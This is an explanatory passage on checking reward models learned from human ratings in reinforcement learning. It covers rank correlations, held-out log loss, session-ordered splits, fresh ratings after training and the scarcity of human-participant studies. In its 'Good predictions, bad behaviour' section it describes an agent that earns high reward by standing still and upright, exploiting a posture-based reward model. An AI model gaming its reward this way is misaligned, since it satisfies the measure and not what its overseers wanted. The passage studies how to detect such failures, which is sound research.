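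One possible reason is that the coefficient counts every pair equally. An agent that already runs well gains nothing from a reward that correctly ranks two ways of falling over. Another is that the coefficient doesn't measure the spacing of the returns, which also affects the policy, as in the earlier choice between steady shuffling and risky striding. A third is that Kharyal and colleagues used trajectories from training, which normally differ between methods, so the coefficients may not be quite comparable.

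Checking a reward by training a policy takes a lot of computation, and Muslimani and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that people can end up tailoring a reward to one algorithm or one version of the environment. A bad policy may also result from the algorithm rather than the reward. Training a second agent on the true reward, where one exists, shows what the algorithm can achieve. The check also needs several training runs to rule out luck. The lunar lander study evaluated each reward with 125 landings, but they came from only five training runs, and landings from the same run are not independent.

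If no true reward exists, people have to judge the new agent's behavior. They should see its clips mixed with clips from other agents, without knowing which agent produced each one.

### Good predictions, bad behaviour

A reward model can predict held-out labels well and still produce a useless policy. Suppose that in the rated clips, the faster the robot walks, the more upright it is. A reward model based only on posture then predicts the ratings about as well as one based on speed. But an agent trained with the posture model can get a high reward by standing still and upright. The held-out clips won't reveal this error if they come from the same attempts as the training clips and never show the robot standing still and upright.

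A few clips whose ratings the model predicts badly hardly affect the average log loss. Suppose two of 1,000 held-out clips show the robot standing still, and the rater calls both bad. If the model gives those labels a probability of 0.001, each adds 6.9 to the total loss instead of a typical 0.6, so the average rises by only 0.013. But the agent is trained to maximise the model's predicted reward. If the model scores standing still highest, the trained robot can stand still nearly all the time, even though only 0.2% of the test clips showed that behaviour.

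One check that uses existing labels is to train the model on clips from the first half of the session and test it on clips from the second half, instead of splitting the clips at random. The later clips show behaviour that the agent had not yet learned when the earlier ones were made, so this split is closer to how the reward model will be used. A change in the rater's standards will also lower accuracy on this split, and telling this apart from the effect of new behaviour requires some repeated clips.

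The better check is to collect new ratings after training. In White and colleagues' user study, for example, fifty ratings of clips from the final policy would have covered what the agent learned after the rater left. If the model predicts "good" for 95% of those clips and the rater labels only 40% "good", the agent has learned behavior that the reward model overrates. The new labels can then go into the next round of training.

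Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can reveal unfamiliar behaviour before anyone rates it. This check isn't reliable, though, because all the networks learned from the same clips and may all predict ratings from posture.

### How often people are involved

Most of these checks don't require human raters, and many researchers run only those. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies published from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithm with people other than the authors. Of the studies that involved participants, only 41% included non-experts, and none described the participants' backgrounds in enough detail.

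The survey covers preferences, so it doesn't show how common tests with human participants are for ratings. White and colleagues ran such tests with only 20 participants, and Kharyal and colleagues with only eight.

Some evidence suggests that results with simulated raters carry over to people. Muslimani and Taylor tested their own preference method with 16 participants on a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, and it did about as well with human labels as with simulated ones. Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between R4 trained on human ratings and R4 trained on simulated ones. Both comparisons used simple tasks, and the researchers had told people what good behaviour looks like, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks where raters have to work out for themselves what they want.
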